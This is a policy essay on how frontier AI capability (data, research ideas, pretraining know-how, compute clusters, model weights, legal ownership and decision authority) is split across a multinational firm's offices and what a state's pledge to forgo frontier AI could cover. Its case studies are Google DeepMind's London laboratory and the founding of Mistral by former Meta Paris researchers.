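# Where the parts of frontier AI capability sit inside a multinational firm, and what a national restraint pledge must cover

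## The six components and what it means for an office to hold one

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, a program that can write text and code, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Few firms can build one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of the data, specialised labour and computing for a leading system at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Most firms that can afford this operate in more than one country. Each has a headquarters state, where the parent company is based, and often one or more host states, where it runs a data centre or an overseas office (a research site outside the headquarters state). A researcher in Paris may therefore work on a model that is trained on chips in Texas and belongs to a company in California.

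This arrangement complicates a restraint pledge, which is a state's formal promise not to develop or acquire frontier AI. What a host state gives up by making the pledge depends on what the firm's office there holds. "AI capability" is too loose a term to describe this, because it covers six components that enter at different steps of the work: data, research ideas, pretraining know-how, a training cluster, model weights and legal ownership.

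### How a firm makes a frontier model

The work starts with data, which includes the text, images, recordings and human-written labels that a model learns from. Developers and contract workers gather examples from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a standard format. This step often crosses borders. Labelling takes a lot of human labour, and Bengio and colleagues list rules on cross-border contracting among the factors that affect it.

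The next component is small experiments. Before a firm commits to a large run, its researchers train many smaller models to find out which designs and data mixtures improve results. Research ideas enter at this stage. These are methods that a researcher can write down and pass on, such as an architecture or a training recipe. Most research computing goes into this kind of exploration. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024 and that the final runs behind its released models accounted for 9.6% of it. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. The share for final runs was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese firms that had just listed in Hong Kong. The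 sample is only three firms, and the figures measure dollars. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the gap in arithmetic performed is probably smaller.

The distinction explains some headlines about cheap models. The Chinese firm DeepSeek reported that the final run of its V3 model used $5.6 million of computing, and said that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. Analysts have put the company's total hardware spending well above $500 million, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation.

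The large pretraining run comes next. A model is a network of small processing units arranged in layers, and its weights are the numbers that record the strength of each connection between units. During the run, software feeds the network billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Its size is the number of arithmetic operations it performs, or FLOP. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives around 500 trillion trillion for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's AI company. This step uses two of the six components. The training cluster is the linked chips, power and networking on which the model trains. Pretraining know-how is the practical skill of keeping such a large run on track, much of it unwritten and spread across a team.

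Pretraining yields a "base model", which the firm refines in post-training. Engineers train it further on narrower datasets and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. Post-training needs moderate computing and a lot of labour. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when the model is used, so an office that only does "later training" may be doing some of the most important work.

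At release, the firm combines the model with filters, search tools and a user interface. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send queries, or it can publish them for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". In either case, the legal owner has the right to set the terms. Legal ownership is the right to license or sell weights, code, patents and trade secrets, and to exclude others from using them. It covers the products of every earlier step, though outsiders usually first encounter it at release.

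### Copying, moving, hiding, replacing

A pledge works differently on each component, depending on how easily someone can copy the component, move it, hide it from an inspector, or replace it after losing it.

| Component | Copy | Move | Hide | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Easy | Easy, though large sets take time | Easy | Web text quickly; paid labels and private records slowly |
| Research ideas | Very easy once someone explains them | With a document, a call or a person | Easy from an inspector, hard from rivals | Often within months, by rediscovery |
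| Pretraining know-how | Slow; people learn it by doing the work | When the team moves | Easy; there is nothing to see | Slow, through practice on large runs |
| Training cluster | Only by building another | Hard | The building hardly at all; its use fairly easily | One to four years, or sooner by renting |
| Model weights | Very easy | Minutes to hours | Easy | Only by training again |
| Legal ownership | Not possible; it is exclusive | By signature | Partly, behind subsidiaries | By negotiation, or by developing something new |

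The contrast is starkest between weights and clusters, as the time needed to transfer a model's weights shows. A model with one trillion parameters (each parameter is one weight), stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. A link that carries 10 gigabits per second moves that file in 1,600 seconds, just under 27 minutes. A real transfer would be somewhat slower, and a careful firm monitors its outgoing traffic. Still, a government that wants to stop the file at the border can use export law but has no physical shipment to inspect.

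The recipient of a model's weights gets nearly the whole value of the training run. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier AI, treats possessing the weights as functionally equivalent to having trained the model, without the expense. The recipient needs suitable chips to run the model, but far fewer than training required.

The largest clusters need roughly as much power as the city of San Diego, which draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware, followed by Colossus 2 with 946 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene with 824. Epoch expects these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. Abilene alone needs about $32 billion in construction and equipment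 and a few thousand construction workers.

The claim that a cluster "takes years to build" is roughly right, with exceptions. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), a trade-press article on Epoch's database, gives a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes the largest sites as going from empty land to operation in under two years. Colossus 1 reportedly took only 122 days, after its builders were told it would take two years. Sending the file over the link is still more than 6,000 times as fast as that build.

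Clusters are also hard to conceal, because their cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. But Epoch AI acknowledges that outsiders often cannot tell who is using the chips inside a finished data centre, and a single site can run many jobs for many users at once. A host state could therefore count the data halls on its territory without knowing whether a frontier training run was under way in any of them.

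Electricity limits which states face this problem on a large scale. AI data centres in the United States may need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Epoch AI estimates that the upper figure is about 5% of average US generation, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's. Either country could still host a few very large sites, but its researchers don't need a site at home to use one. A signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel the 10,000 kilometres between Texas and Tokyo, while a model takes around ten seconds to write a long answer, so a user would hardly notice the distance. Nor would an engineer who starts a training job from another continent.

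### What staff carry in their heads

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues group research ideas and know-how as "algorithmic insights", which they define as novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They drew on a workshop and interviews with twenty experts, mostly from security. A firm can restrict weights to a few servers and forbid copies on laptops, but insights are spread across code, internal documents, chat messages and people's memories. The experts saw little relation between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. For example, the attention mechanism, on which nearly all current language models rely, is compact enough that it could have leaked in a conversation at a party.

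*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that so many teams take part in gathering data and training a model that many people end up with access to its weights. An office abroad that houses one of those teams may well have access too.

Ideas are valuable because they can replace hardware. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing that a language model needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training method helps only an actor with enough computing, data and engineering talent, or one who can sell it to such an actor. An actor with those resources can keep using the method to build new models, whereas a weights file gives its holder the use of only one.

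Separating know-how from ideas makes sense because the written record is selective. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a long account of model training by a company best known for hosting open models, says that research reports show only what worked and leave out the night-time debugging, the sudden jumps in error and the subtle faults in how software splits a model across chips. The playbook is an attempt to record such things, and the line between the two components shifts as more know-how is written down.

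Laboratories can sometimes replace ideas they have lost, or never had, within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists the usual routes: gossip, staff who change employers, and reconstruction from public hints. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories followed OpenAI's o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, within months. But a laboratory that understood a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, and MiniMax and Z.ai still spend more on experiments than on final runs. Replacing ideas quickly is therefore mostly possible for laboratories that already have a computing cluster.

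### Four ways of holding a component

"The office has the model" can mean four things. The office has custody if it keeps the model on its premises, even if someone else owns it. It has access if it is allowed to use the model. It has the ability to reproduce the model if its staff have learned through practice how to make it again, and they take that ability with them when they move. It has title if it legally owns the model, even while someone else uses it.

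An engineer abroad who can query the firm's model has access. She lacks custody because the weights stay on a server in another country, and neither she nor her office has title because the parent company owns them. If headquarters closes her account, the office loses its access to the model and keeps only what she has learned.

A cluster's owner and its user can be different firms, even competitors. Epoch AI's table of the largest sites lists Musk's SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic, a competitor, as its user. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes this as a change of business model, with SpaceX renting out capacity to Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI was already renting the computing it used in 2024, when it owned no significant amount. If a state pledged only that its firms would own no training cluster, they could still rent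 one, as leading developers already do.

Different parties can also hold the same weights in different ways. A firm that publishes an open-weight model gives custody to everyone who downloads the file, and usually keeps title and attaches a licence. A thief would have custody without title. Know-how fits the scheme less well, since nobody has title to an engineer's skill, though her employer may own the trade secrets she works with. None of the four ways of holding a component amounts to decision authority, the power to choose what to train and release. The difficult question about Google DeepMind in London is who holds that authority.

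Query access to a model can also be used to reproduce part of its capability. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and needs only permission to ask the teacher questions. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this to its Claude models, in MiniMax's case through more than 13 million exchanges. When DeepSeek distilled its own R1 model, which scores 79.8% on the AIME mathematics competition, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses, on evidence it calls patchy, that distillation reduces the computing a developer needs several-fold, but not enough to close a tenfold gap. A pledge that did not restrict query access would therefore leave open a slow and incomplete route to reproduction, again for those with chips of their own.

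### Which offices matter, and what a state can give up

Firms open several kinds of site abroad. A sales office signs contracts and supports customers. It has the same access as its customers, and if it closed, the host state would lose some jobs but no component. Product engineers build applications on top of a finished model or adapt it to a local market. They usually need only access, but a product office that does its own post-training holds ideas and perhaps a copy of the weights, so it belongs in the analysis. Core research laboratories matter most, because their staff design the architectures, run the experiments and sometimes run the pretraining itself. A data centre may have custody of a cluster and of weights without any researchers on site. A list of what the staff can log in to, and of what they could rebuild if they lost that login, would be a better guide to what an office holds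 than its name.

A host state that promises to forgo frontier AI can give up only the components under its authority, which covers the things and people on its territory. It can refuse a cluster a grid connection, order a firm to erase weights from a local server, and forbid certain work in a local laboratory. It cannot surrender title that a parent company holds elsewhere, or delete a file on a foreign server that its residents merely query. Know-how is the hard case, because the people who have it live in the host state and can leave. If the state bans pretraining work in Paris, the same team can resume it at another of the firm's offices with everything they knew before. Whoever drafts the pledge has to decide whether the state has then given the component up or only sent it abroad.

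## Google DeepMind in London

Google DeepMind develops Gemini, Google's family of frontier models. It began as DeepMind, a London start-up that Demis Hassabis co-founded in 2010 and Google bought in 2014. Its headquarters are still in London, but its owner is Alphabet, Google's parent company in Mountain View, California. Hassabis ran it from London until 5 August 2026, when he gave up daily management and Koray Kavukcuoglu, who works from Mountain View, took over. The London office stayed open, but Britain lost decision authority, which none of the six components covers.

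### From the sale to the merger

Google paid £400 million for DeepMind, according to ThePrint's *London’s DeepMind loss leaves a very bitter taste* (2026), a syndicated Bloomberg column. Hindustan Times' *Inside Google's AI reset* puts the price at an estimated $650 million, about the same sum at the exchange rate of the time. British politicians took little notice. Davies found no formal government statement on the sale in *A Lost Decade?*, an essay on Britain's industrial policy for AI. Parliament's record for the year of the sale mentions DeepMind once, in a House of Lords debate on research funding several months later.

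DeepMind cited access to computing power as a reason for selling itself to Google in 2014. The laboratory had ideas and people but needed a richer firm's chips. In 2018 the investor Ian Hogarth asked whether the government should have blocked the sale, and whether it might still buy DeepMind back and make it independent. What the government would have acquired depends on which company in the group owned each asset, and that ownership was about to change.

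DeepMind's *Unaudited Abbreviated Accounts* (2014) record that Hassabis, his co-founders Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and the investor Jaan Tallinn resigned as directors of the British company on 24 January 2014. Three new directors joined the same day. Hassabis continued to run the laboratory, so within weeks of the sale, someone outside the board had the power to set the research programme.

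In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, based in Mountain View, and Hassabis led the combined unit. In ThePrint's words, "Externally, DeepMind was a US takeover. Internally, it became a British one." For a while, an executive in the host state directed research in the headquarters state, the reverse of the usual arrangement. The two groups of researchers stayed on their own continents. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg's Love, Ghaffary and colleagues that this complicated decisions and frustrated staff on both sides (*Google shifts AI leadership to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI*).

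### Who pays the London company and who owns its work

"Google DeepMind" is the name of a unit whose staff and property belong to several companies. The British one is DeepMind Technologies Limited. Its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 show that it works as a contractor to other Alphabet companies, whose payments for research and development made up all of its £1,325 million turnover. It charges them its costs plus a margin, and its turnover exceeded its administrative expenses of £1,114 million by about 19%. Google LLC, an intermediate parent, has promised in writing to support DeepMind Technologies financially for at least twelve months.

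Staff and related costs made up £1,012 million of those expenses. DeepMind Technologies paid this money to other Alphabet companies because they directly employ its workforce. Its directors list the failure of those companies to attract and keep talent as a business risk. If Britain ordered DeepMind Technologies to dismiss its pretraining researchers, the company could reply that it employs none. An order would therefore have to cover the work that people do on British territory, whoever pays their salaries.

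The accounts give less information about who owns the results. Under contract research the client usually owns what it pays for, but the filing does not give the intellectual property terms. The only intangible asset on the balance sheet is £1.2 million of goodwill. This does not prove that the company owns nothing else of value, because it treats research spending as a cost in the year it occurs, so a patent, an algorithm or a model made by its own researchers would not appear there.

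DeepMind's accounts for 2019 provide firmer evidence. They record that on 31 October of that year the company distributed intellectual property assets to another Alphabet company as part of a wider reorganisation. The assets had a book value of nil, as one would expect if DeepMind had developed them itself. It is unclear which assets they were, or whether the recipient was British or American. But a government that followed Hogarth's suggestion and bought the London company after that date would have acquired less than one that bought it when he wrote.

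Patent records suggest the same, with some gaps. Listings by Trea, a patent database, show grants from 2021 and 2022 in the name of DeepMind Technologies. An application that the US patent office published in June 2025 is in the name of GDM Holding LLC, an American company. IPqwery's *DeepMind Technologies Limited*, from another database, lists both companies as owners of an application from June 2025 on a method for training models with rewards. It also lists both as owners of an application from December 2025 about partitioning, which means dividing a model into parts that separate machines can handle. The American company is therefore listed as co-owner of a written method close to the pretraining know-how that engineers usually learn by practice.

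The listings support the claim that an American company now has title to at least some of the laboratory's recent inventions. They do not prove that the older patents changed hands. Proving that would require an assignment recorded in the official registers, and commercial databases do not always reproduce those records. International applications can also name different applicants for different countries, so the two companies may not have equal rights everywhere. Gleanmark's *DEEPMIND Trademark* lists Google LLC as the owner of the US registration for the DeepMind name.

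### Computers, weights and data

The accounts are much clearer about hardware. By the end of 2024, DeepMind Technologies had written off all £709,000 of the information technology it had bought over the years. Its only purchase of physical assets that year was £6,000 of furniture and fittings. By comparison, Google has pledged capital spending of up to $205 billion in 2026, according to Love and colleagues.

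Electricity use is a useful check because a firm can rent chips without owning them. DeepMind reported using 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of electricity and heating in 2024, an average of about 840 kilowatts. The New Carlisle site, the largest in Epoch AI's ranking, would use that much energy in roughly seven hours at full load. DeepMind's reported use is comparable to that of a few office buildings and too low for training a frontier model.

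The electricity figure covers only operations that the company controls. If another part of Alphabet ran a data centre in Britain, its electricity use would not appear in DeepMind's total. A firm can also spread one training run across several data centres, so Gemini may not be trained at a single site. The accounts therefore rule out a frontier cluster controlled by DeepMind Technologies, but they do not show where Google trains Gemini.

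One line in the filing might reflect the use of someone else's computers. Administrative expenses other than staff and related costs fell from about £564 million in 2023 to about £102 million in 2024, and the company attributes the overall drop in expenses to lower charges from the rest of the group. Computing could account for much of the difference, but the company does not itemise it. Even if it does, the researchers would not necessarily have lost any access, because Alphabet may have booked the bill elsewhere.

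There is less evidence about the weights. London staff who work on Gemini very likely have access to them, since Google DeepMind states in its 2025 safety paper that many people end up with such access. But the accounts do not show whether a copy is stored on a server in Britain, where the government could order Google to erase it.

The accounts also contain no information about what data was used to train Gemini or where Google keeps it. Their only reference to data concerns the legal risk of moving personal information between Britain and the European Union.

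### Ideas and know-how

London's main strength is its people. Kavukcuoglu led their earlier work on DQN, a program that learned to play video games, and on WaveNet, which generated realistic speech. Davies cites a 2023 count of the 100 most-cited recent AI papers, in which Britain's share of citations was 7.2% with DeepMind and 1.9% without it. One foreign-owned laboratory thus accounted for nearly three-quarters of Britain's share. The count covers only published research.

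Since then the laboratory has published more cautiously. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the laboratory had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Fortune (2026) recounts that the aim was to keep competitors from benefiting, and that it became especially hard to publish work that might expose weaknesses in Google's products. Six months is a long delay in this field because rivals often rediscover a method within months.

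When DeepMind published freely, a researcher at a London university could read about a new method at about the same time as a rival in California. Under the embargo, a Google employee in Mountain View may see it months before the London researcher does. The embargo strengthens Alphabet's control over the idea without giving Britain any more.

The policy may also have led some staff to leave the laboratory. Of the people who left DeepMind in the preceding twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to figures from the data firm Zeki that Fortune reported. Zeki's researchers suggest that tighter publication rules weakened one of the main attractions for scientists. That is plausible, but Gemini was also running late and rivals were offering large sums. The timing alone cannot show which of these caused the departures. The percentages cover DeepMind as a whole,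 with no separate figure for London.

Google has tried to slow such departures with non-compete clauses, which former employees described in 2025. According to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*, the clauses kept staff from joining rival firms for months after they resigned, and the company applied them especially to people on key projects such as Gemini. Some senior researchers faced a year of garden leave, when they would still be paid after resigning but could not take another job, and one of them told Business Insider that this was "forever in AI."

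These clauses delay the movement of know-how from one firm to another, but they don't stop it from leaving the host state within the same firm. Kavukcuoglu moved from London to Mountain View without changing employer, and so did Sebastian Borgeaud, who heads an important effort on AI coding. An engineer who makes this move may then be easier for a competitor to hire, because California generally refuses to enforce non-compete clauses.

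The delay is also temporary. Former DeepMind staff have founded or joined other companies, including the French developer Mistral, and some have stayed in Britain. Simon Bouton, a 13-year veteran who oversaw DeepMind's operational staff, was planning to join CuspAI, a London start-up, when Love and colleagues wrote. David Silver, one of the laboratory's best-known researchers, left earlier in 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in seed capital, enough to rent a lot of computing. A researcher who leaves Google with valuable know-how may therefore be able to use it again quite soon.

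### What moved in August 2026

Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced the new structure to staff and the public in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Sundar Pichai is the chief executive of Google and Alphabet. In his message, which appears in The Free Press Journal's *With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum*, he put Kavukcuoglu in charge of Gemini model development, frontier research, and the teams for the Gemini app and for outside developers. Kavukcuoglu became a senior vice-president reporting directly to Pichai, and Google retired the title of chief executive of the unit.

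Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. He remains in London, where he advises the laboratory's teams, works with Pichai on strategy and gives more time to Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*. He presumably still has a lot of influence. But Kavukcuoglu now reports to Pichai, and both work in California, so if Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu disagreed about which Gemini model to train next, Pichai would probably decide.

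In practice, the shift began well before the announcement. *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Semafor report that Hassabis had been handing over Gemini and consumer AI for about a year. A Google employee told Love and colleagues that Pichai and Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, were often on the floor where the Gemini staff work, while Hassabis was rarely there. In June, Brin said that Kavukcuoglu "actually organises the groups and has them deliver stuff". A British official who relied on job titles would have noticed the change months late.

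Most of the researchers seem to have stayed in London. Google said the city remained an important hub for its AI talent, and it had recently unveiled a new office there. Love and colleagues name Kavukcuoglu and Borgeaud as people who moved, and mention others who quit, but they describe no general transfer of staff. Without a headcount, it is only an inference that most stayed, and staff could still move gradually. ThePrint points out that valuable jobs tend to gather where executives make the big decisions.

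Governments have usually tried to protect jobs when a foreign company buys a domestic one. When the Japanese group SoftBank bought the British chip designer Arm in 2016, it promised to increase the number of employees in Cambridge. If Google had made a similar promise about London in 2014, the events of August 2026 might not have broken it, because the staff could stay and even grow in number while someone in another country decided what they worked on.

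That is a good reason to treat decision authority as a seventh component, with different properties from the other six. A firm cannot copy it, because two people cannot both have the final say. A firm can move it with a memo, and it also moves if the senior executive who holds it relocates. An organisation chart appears to show who holds it, but the chart may be out of date, as happened in the year before August 2026. The parent company can replace it at will by appointing someone else.

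Control over Gemini does not follow legal ownership. Alphabet owned the whole business from 2014 but let someone in London run it for twelve years. The directors of DeepMind Technologies did not gain or lose that control either. In 2024 the company's only directors were Kenneth Yi, who had joined the board on the day the founders left it, and Valentine Bohan. Neither Hassabis nor Kavukcuoglu was a director. A British court can give orders to the directors, but the person who decides how Gemini develops is outside their company.

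### Why it moved

Google presents the change as Hassabis's own choice. Pichai told staff that he and Hassabis had long discussed a role that would let Hassabis focus fully on shaping artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that rivals human cognition. Hassabis wrote that AGI was "close at hand" and that he wanted time for the larger questions it raises. This fits other accounts of him, such as Constantin's description of a scientist who never much liked being a technology executive and had been drifting away from the daily work for a year.

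The other explanation is commercial. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Pro, then Google's next flagship model, was months behind its June launch target. Noam Shazeer, who had helped lead Gemini, had gone to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper had gone to Anthropic. Hindustan Times reports that some people who had worked with Hassabis told Reuters he put scientific goals ahead of near-term revenue. The Financial Times described the move as an attempt to turn London's research culture into a business built around AI products, with more influence for Brin. Insider.gr's *Google*, a Greek summary of that report, adds that the three leading Western laboratories now all direct their model development from California.

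Both accounts can be true. Hassabis's preferences explain why he left the job, while the commercial account better explains why his successor does it from Mountain View, under Pichai and without the old title. But the commercial account rests largely on unnamed sources, and the new structure did not satisfy everyone in California. Jeff Dean, the laboratory's chief scientist, left on the same day with three other Google veterans to start a company called Discovery Loop. One of them, Oriol Vinyals, had also helped lead Gemini, leaving Kavukcuoglu as the only one of its leaders still at Google.

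The choice was Alphabet's under both accounts, but for Britain they differ mainly in how long the change will last. A later head of the unit might run it from London again if authority moved because one man wanted to do other work. That is much less likely if Alphabet wants its AI leaders in one building so that they can make decisions faster.

### What Britain received in the 2025 memorandum

Eight months before the change, Britain had signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed on behalf of the Crown. The other party is Google LLC of Mountain View, named in the text as "Google DeepMind". Hassabis signed for it as chief executive.

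Britain mainly gets access to the laboratory's tools and models. Its scientists receive priority access to several research tools, including AlphaGenome for genetics and WeatherNext for weather forecasting. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gets "priority technical access" to frontier models and exchanges information with the laboratory about their capabilities. The memorandum does not define this access, which could range from early use of a finished model to closer inspection of one still in development. A British pledge to forgo frontier AI would have to specify whether the institute could continue this testing.

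Other parts are even less definite. Google DeepMind "may offer" engineering help to government departments, and together with Google Cloud it will "explore" a Gemini package for them. Google DeepMind will also work with the government and British scientists to choose which new datasets to prioritise in fields such as fusion energy. Data is perhaps the only component that Britain itself contributes to this relationship, since some of those datasets would come from its research institutions.

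The memorandum does not cover where Google keeps weights or trains models. It does not require Google to keep any researchers in London, and it gives the government no vote or veto over what the laboratory builds. It is voluntary and not legally binding, and it lasts 36 months, so even the access could stop without a breach of contract. It did not require Google to consult the department before Hassabis gave up the post in which he had signed it.

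### What London holds

The table gives the position after August 2026. "Not established" means the accounts, patent listings and press reports do not settle the point, though Google may have disclosed the answer elsewhere.

| Component | What London holds | What is not established |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Probably access for staff who need it | Where Google stores it and which company has title |
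| Research ideas | A large share of the laboratory's output, which colleagues in California can also use | How much of the current Gemini recipe came from London |
| Pretraining know-how | Probably a substantial part, in the heads of people who live there | How many London staff work on pretraining |
| Training cluster | No significant hardware in DeepMind Technologies' own hands | Where Google trains Gemini, and whether any of it happens in Britain |
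| Model weights | Very likely access | Whether a copy is in Britain and which company has title |
| Legal ownership | Some older patents in the British company's name, unless it has since assigned them | Which assets left in 2019, who received them, and whether older patents followed |
| Decision authority | Advice and strategy, through Hassabis | How much weight his advice carries |

The staff bill of about £1 billion a year is the best available measure of what Britain could withhold. If it banned frontier research on its territory, Google would lose the work of those staff until they moved abroad or it replaced them, either of which would be slow and expensive. But the executive in Mountain View could still order the next training run.

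## Meta's Paris laboratory and the founding of Mistral

Three researchers founded Mistral, a French AI developer, in 2023. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix came from the American company Meta, where they had helped make the language model LLaMA. Arthur Mensch came from DeepMind. Within months they had trained a competitive model without using Meta's computers. Their departure is a test of whether pretraining know-how can leave an overseas office, because they could take very little else with them.

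### The LLaMA run

Meta opened the Paris branch of FAIR, its Fundamental AI Research laboratory, in 2015, and Llama began there, according to Sifted. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in 2025 that about a dozen researchers at the Paris laboratory produced the first version, according to Blockchain News. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) lists the affiliation of its 14 authors only as "Meta AI". An unsigned online commentary on the paper, also titled *LLaMA*, places Hugo Touvron, Thibaut Lavril and Gautier Izacard in Paris, but some of the other authors may have worked elsewhere.

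The largest of the four LLaMA models has 65.2 billion parameters and trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how the weights should change. The size of the run was therefore

6 × (6.52 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

Meta used 2,048 of Nvidia's A100 chips, each of which processed about 380 tokens a second, so the run took about 21 days. Under the paper's assumptions about power use, the chips and their cooling drew around 0.9 megawatts. Training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 900 times as much computation.

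Touvron and colleagues estimate that they used the 2,048 chips for about five months and consumed 2,638 megawatt-hours of electricity. The final runs for the four published models used only 777 megawatt-hours, or 29% of the total, and the largest model alone used 17%. The paper does not itemise the rest, but it presumably went on experiments and on runs that failed or that the team abandoned. Someone who had been through those five months could skip many of the experiments the next time.

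It is unclear where the chips were. The paper estimates emissions using the average carbon intensity of the US electricity grid, but only to compare several models as if they had all been trained in one data centre. The Paris researchers clearly had access to a cluster, but nothing in the paper shows that their office had custody of one.

The LLaMA paper thanks three colleagues for help with training stability, two for help with removing duplicate data, and Meta's whole AI infrastructure team. Some of the know-how behind LLaMA therefore belonged to people who were not among its authors and may never have worked in Paris.

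### The weights leak

Meta AI (2023) announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. Meta offered the weights under a non-commercial licence to researchers who applied. About a week later someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous internet forum, and copies spread quickly. The largest model takes up about 130 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit link can carry in under two minutes. Meta still owned the weights but could no longer control who held copies.

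The leak was useful to people with little hardware. LLaMA-13B, the second-smallest model, ran on a single chip. Touvron and colleagues found that brief further training on written instructions raised the largest model's score on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, from 63.4% to 68.9%. But anyone who wanted to train a better base model would still have needed a cluster and a team that knew how to use it. The leak gave Mistral's founders no advantage over other developers because anyone could download the weights.

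### What the founders took with them

*Meta's Llama AI team has been bleeding talent*, a Business Insider article, used LinkedIn profiles to trace where LLaMA's 14 authors went. Seven had left Meta by the end of June 2023, and four of them went to Mistral: Lample, Lacroix, Lavril and Marie-Anne Lachaux. Baptiste Rozière followed in August 2024. By May 2025 only three of the 14 remained at Meta, and the 11 who had left had spent more than five years there on average.

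Mensch had co-authored DeepMind's 2022 study of how to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more training data. The LLaMA paper started from that study but aimed for a model that would be cheap to run. It reports that the DeepMind results favoured training a 10-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, whereas LLaMA's 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion. Training a small model for so long costs more at first but saves money every time someone uses it. Anyone could read about this research idea in the paper.

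Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, about three months after Lacroix left Meta. In the company's own tests, the model outperformed the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's newer model. Mistral replaced Meta's cluster with computers that belonged to others. In its paper on Mistral 7B, the company thanks CoreWeave, an American cloud company, for help with its cluster, and the operators of Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Bologna, for computing resources.

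A start-up could afford to train such a model in 2023. Mistral did not publish how much computing its model required, but LLaMA's smallest model took 82,432 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $165,000, and the largest model would have cost about $2 million. These figures cover only the final training runs, but Mistral had raised €105 million in June 2023, so it could also pay for many experiments.

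The founders had to leave behind Meta's cluster, internal code, records of failed experiments and the infrastructure staff who had supported them. They had no right to sell a product built on LLaMA's weights. The training data was a smaller loss, because Meta had used only publicly available sources and had published the proportions, including 67% from one large collection of web pages. A team that understood the filtering could assemble something similar.

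This know-how moved from an American company's laboratory to a French company in the same city. If France had pledged in early 2023 to forgo frontier AI, and had carried out the pledge by closing Meta's laboratory, the same people could have continued at Mistral unless the pledge also covered pretraining work by French firms. A non-compete clause like Google DeepMind's might have delayed them for a while.

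### The part that papers leave out

The LLaMA paper gives the architecture, data mixture, learning rate and batch size, but experience with the run was still valuable because it built tacit knowledge, which is what people know how to do but cannot fully put into words. In pretraining, much of this knowledge is the ability to notice problems when the software reports no error.

Hugging Face's training playbook gives an example from the training of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. The error curve looked normal, but after about a trillion tokens the model was doing worse on tests than an older model little more than half its size had done at the same stage. The engineers eventually traced the problem to the way they had split each layer across chips. The chips should have started from different random numbers, but a mistake in the code gave them the same ones. The engineers fixed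 it and restarted the run from the beginning.

Now that Hugging Face has described this fault, other developers can check for it. It is harder to write down how the engineers knew that the scores were too low and which causes to rule out first. They could compare the scores with an older run of their own, which a new team would not have.

The LLaMA paper has a similar gap. It thanks three people for their work on training stability without describing what had been unstable. An outsider could copy every published setting and still not know what those three people would do if a run began to fail.

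### What Meta kept

Meta kept the ability to make language models after Mistral's founders left. It released Llama 2 in July 2023, when half of the original Llama authors had already gone. Know-how can stay with colleagues and also leave with people who resign, so both Meta and Mistral could use it. A state that wanted to remove this know-how from its territory would have to account for everyone who had learned it.

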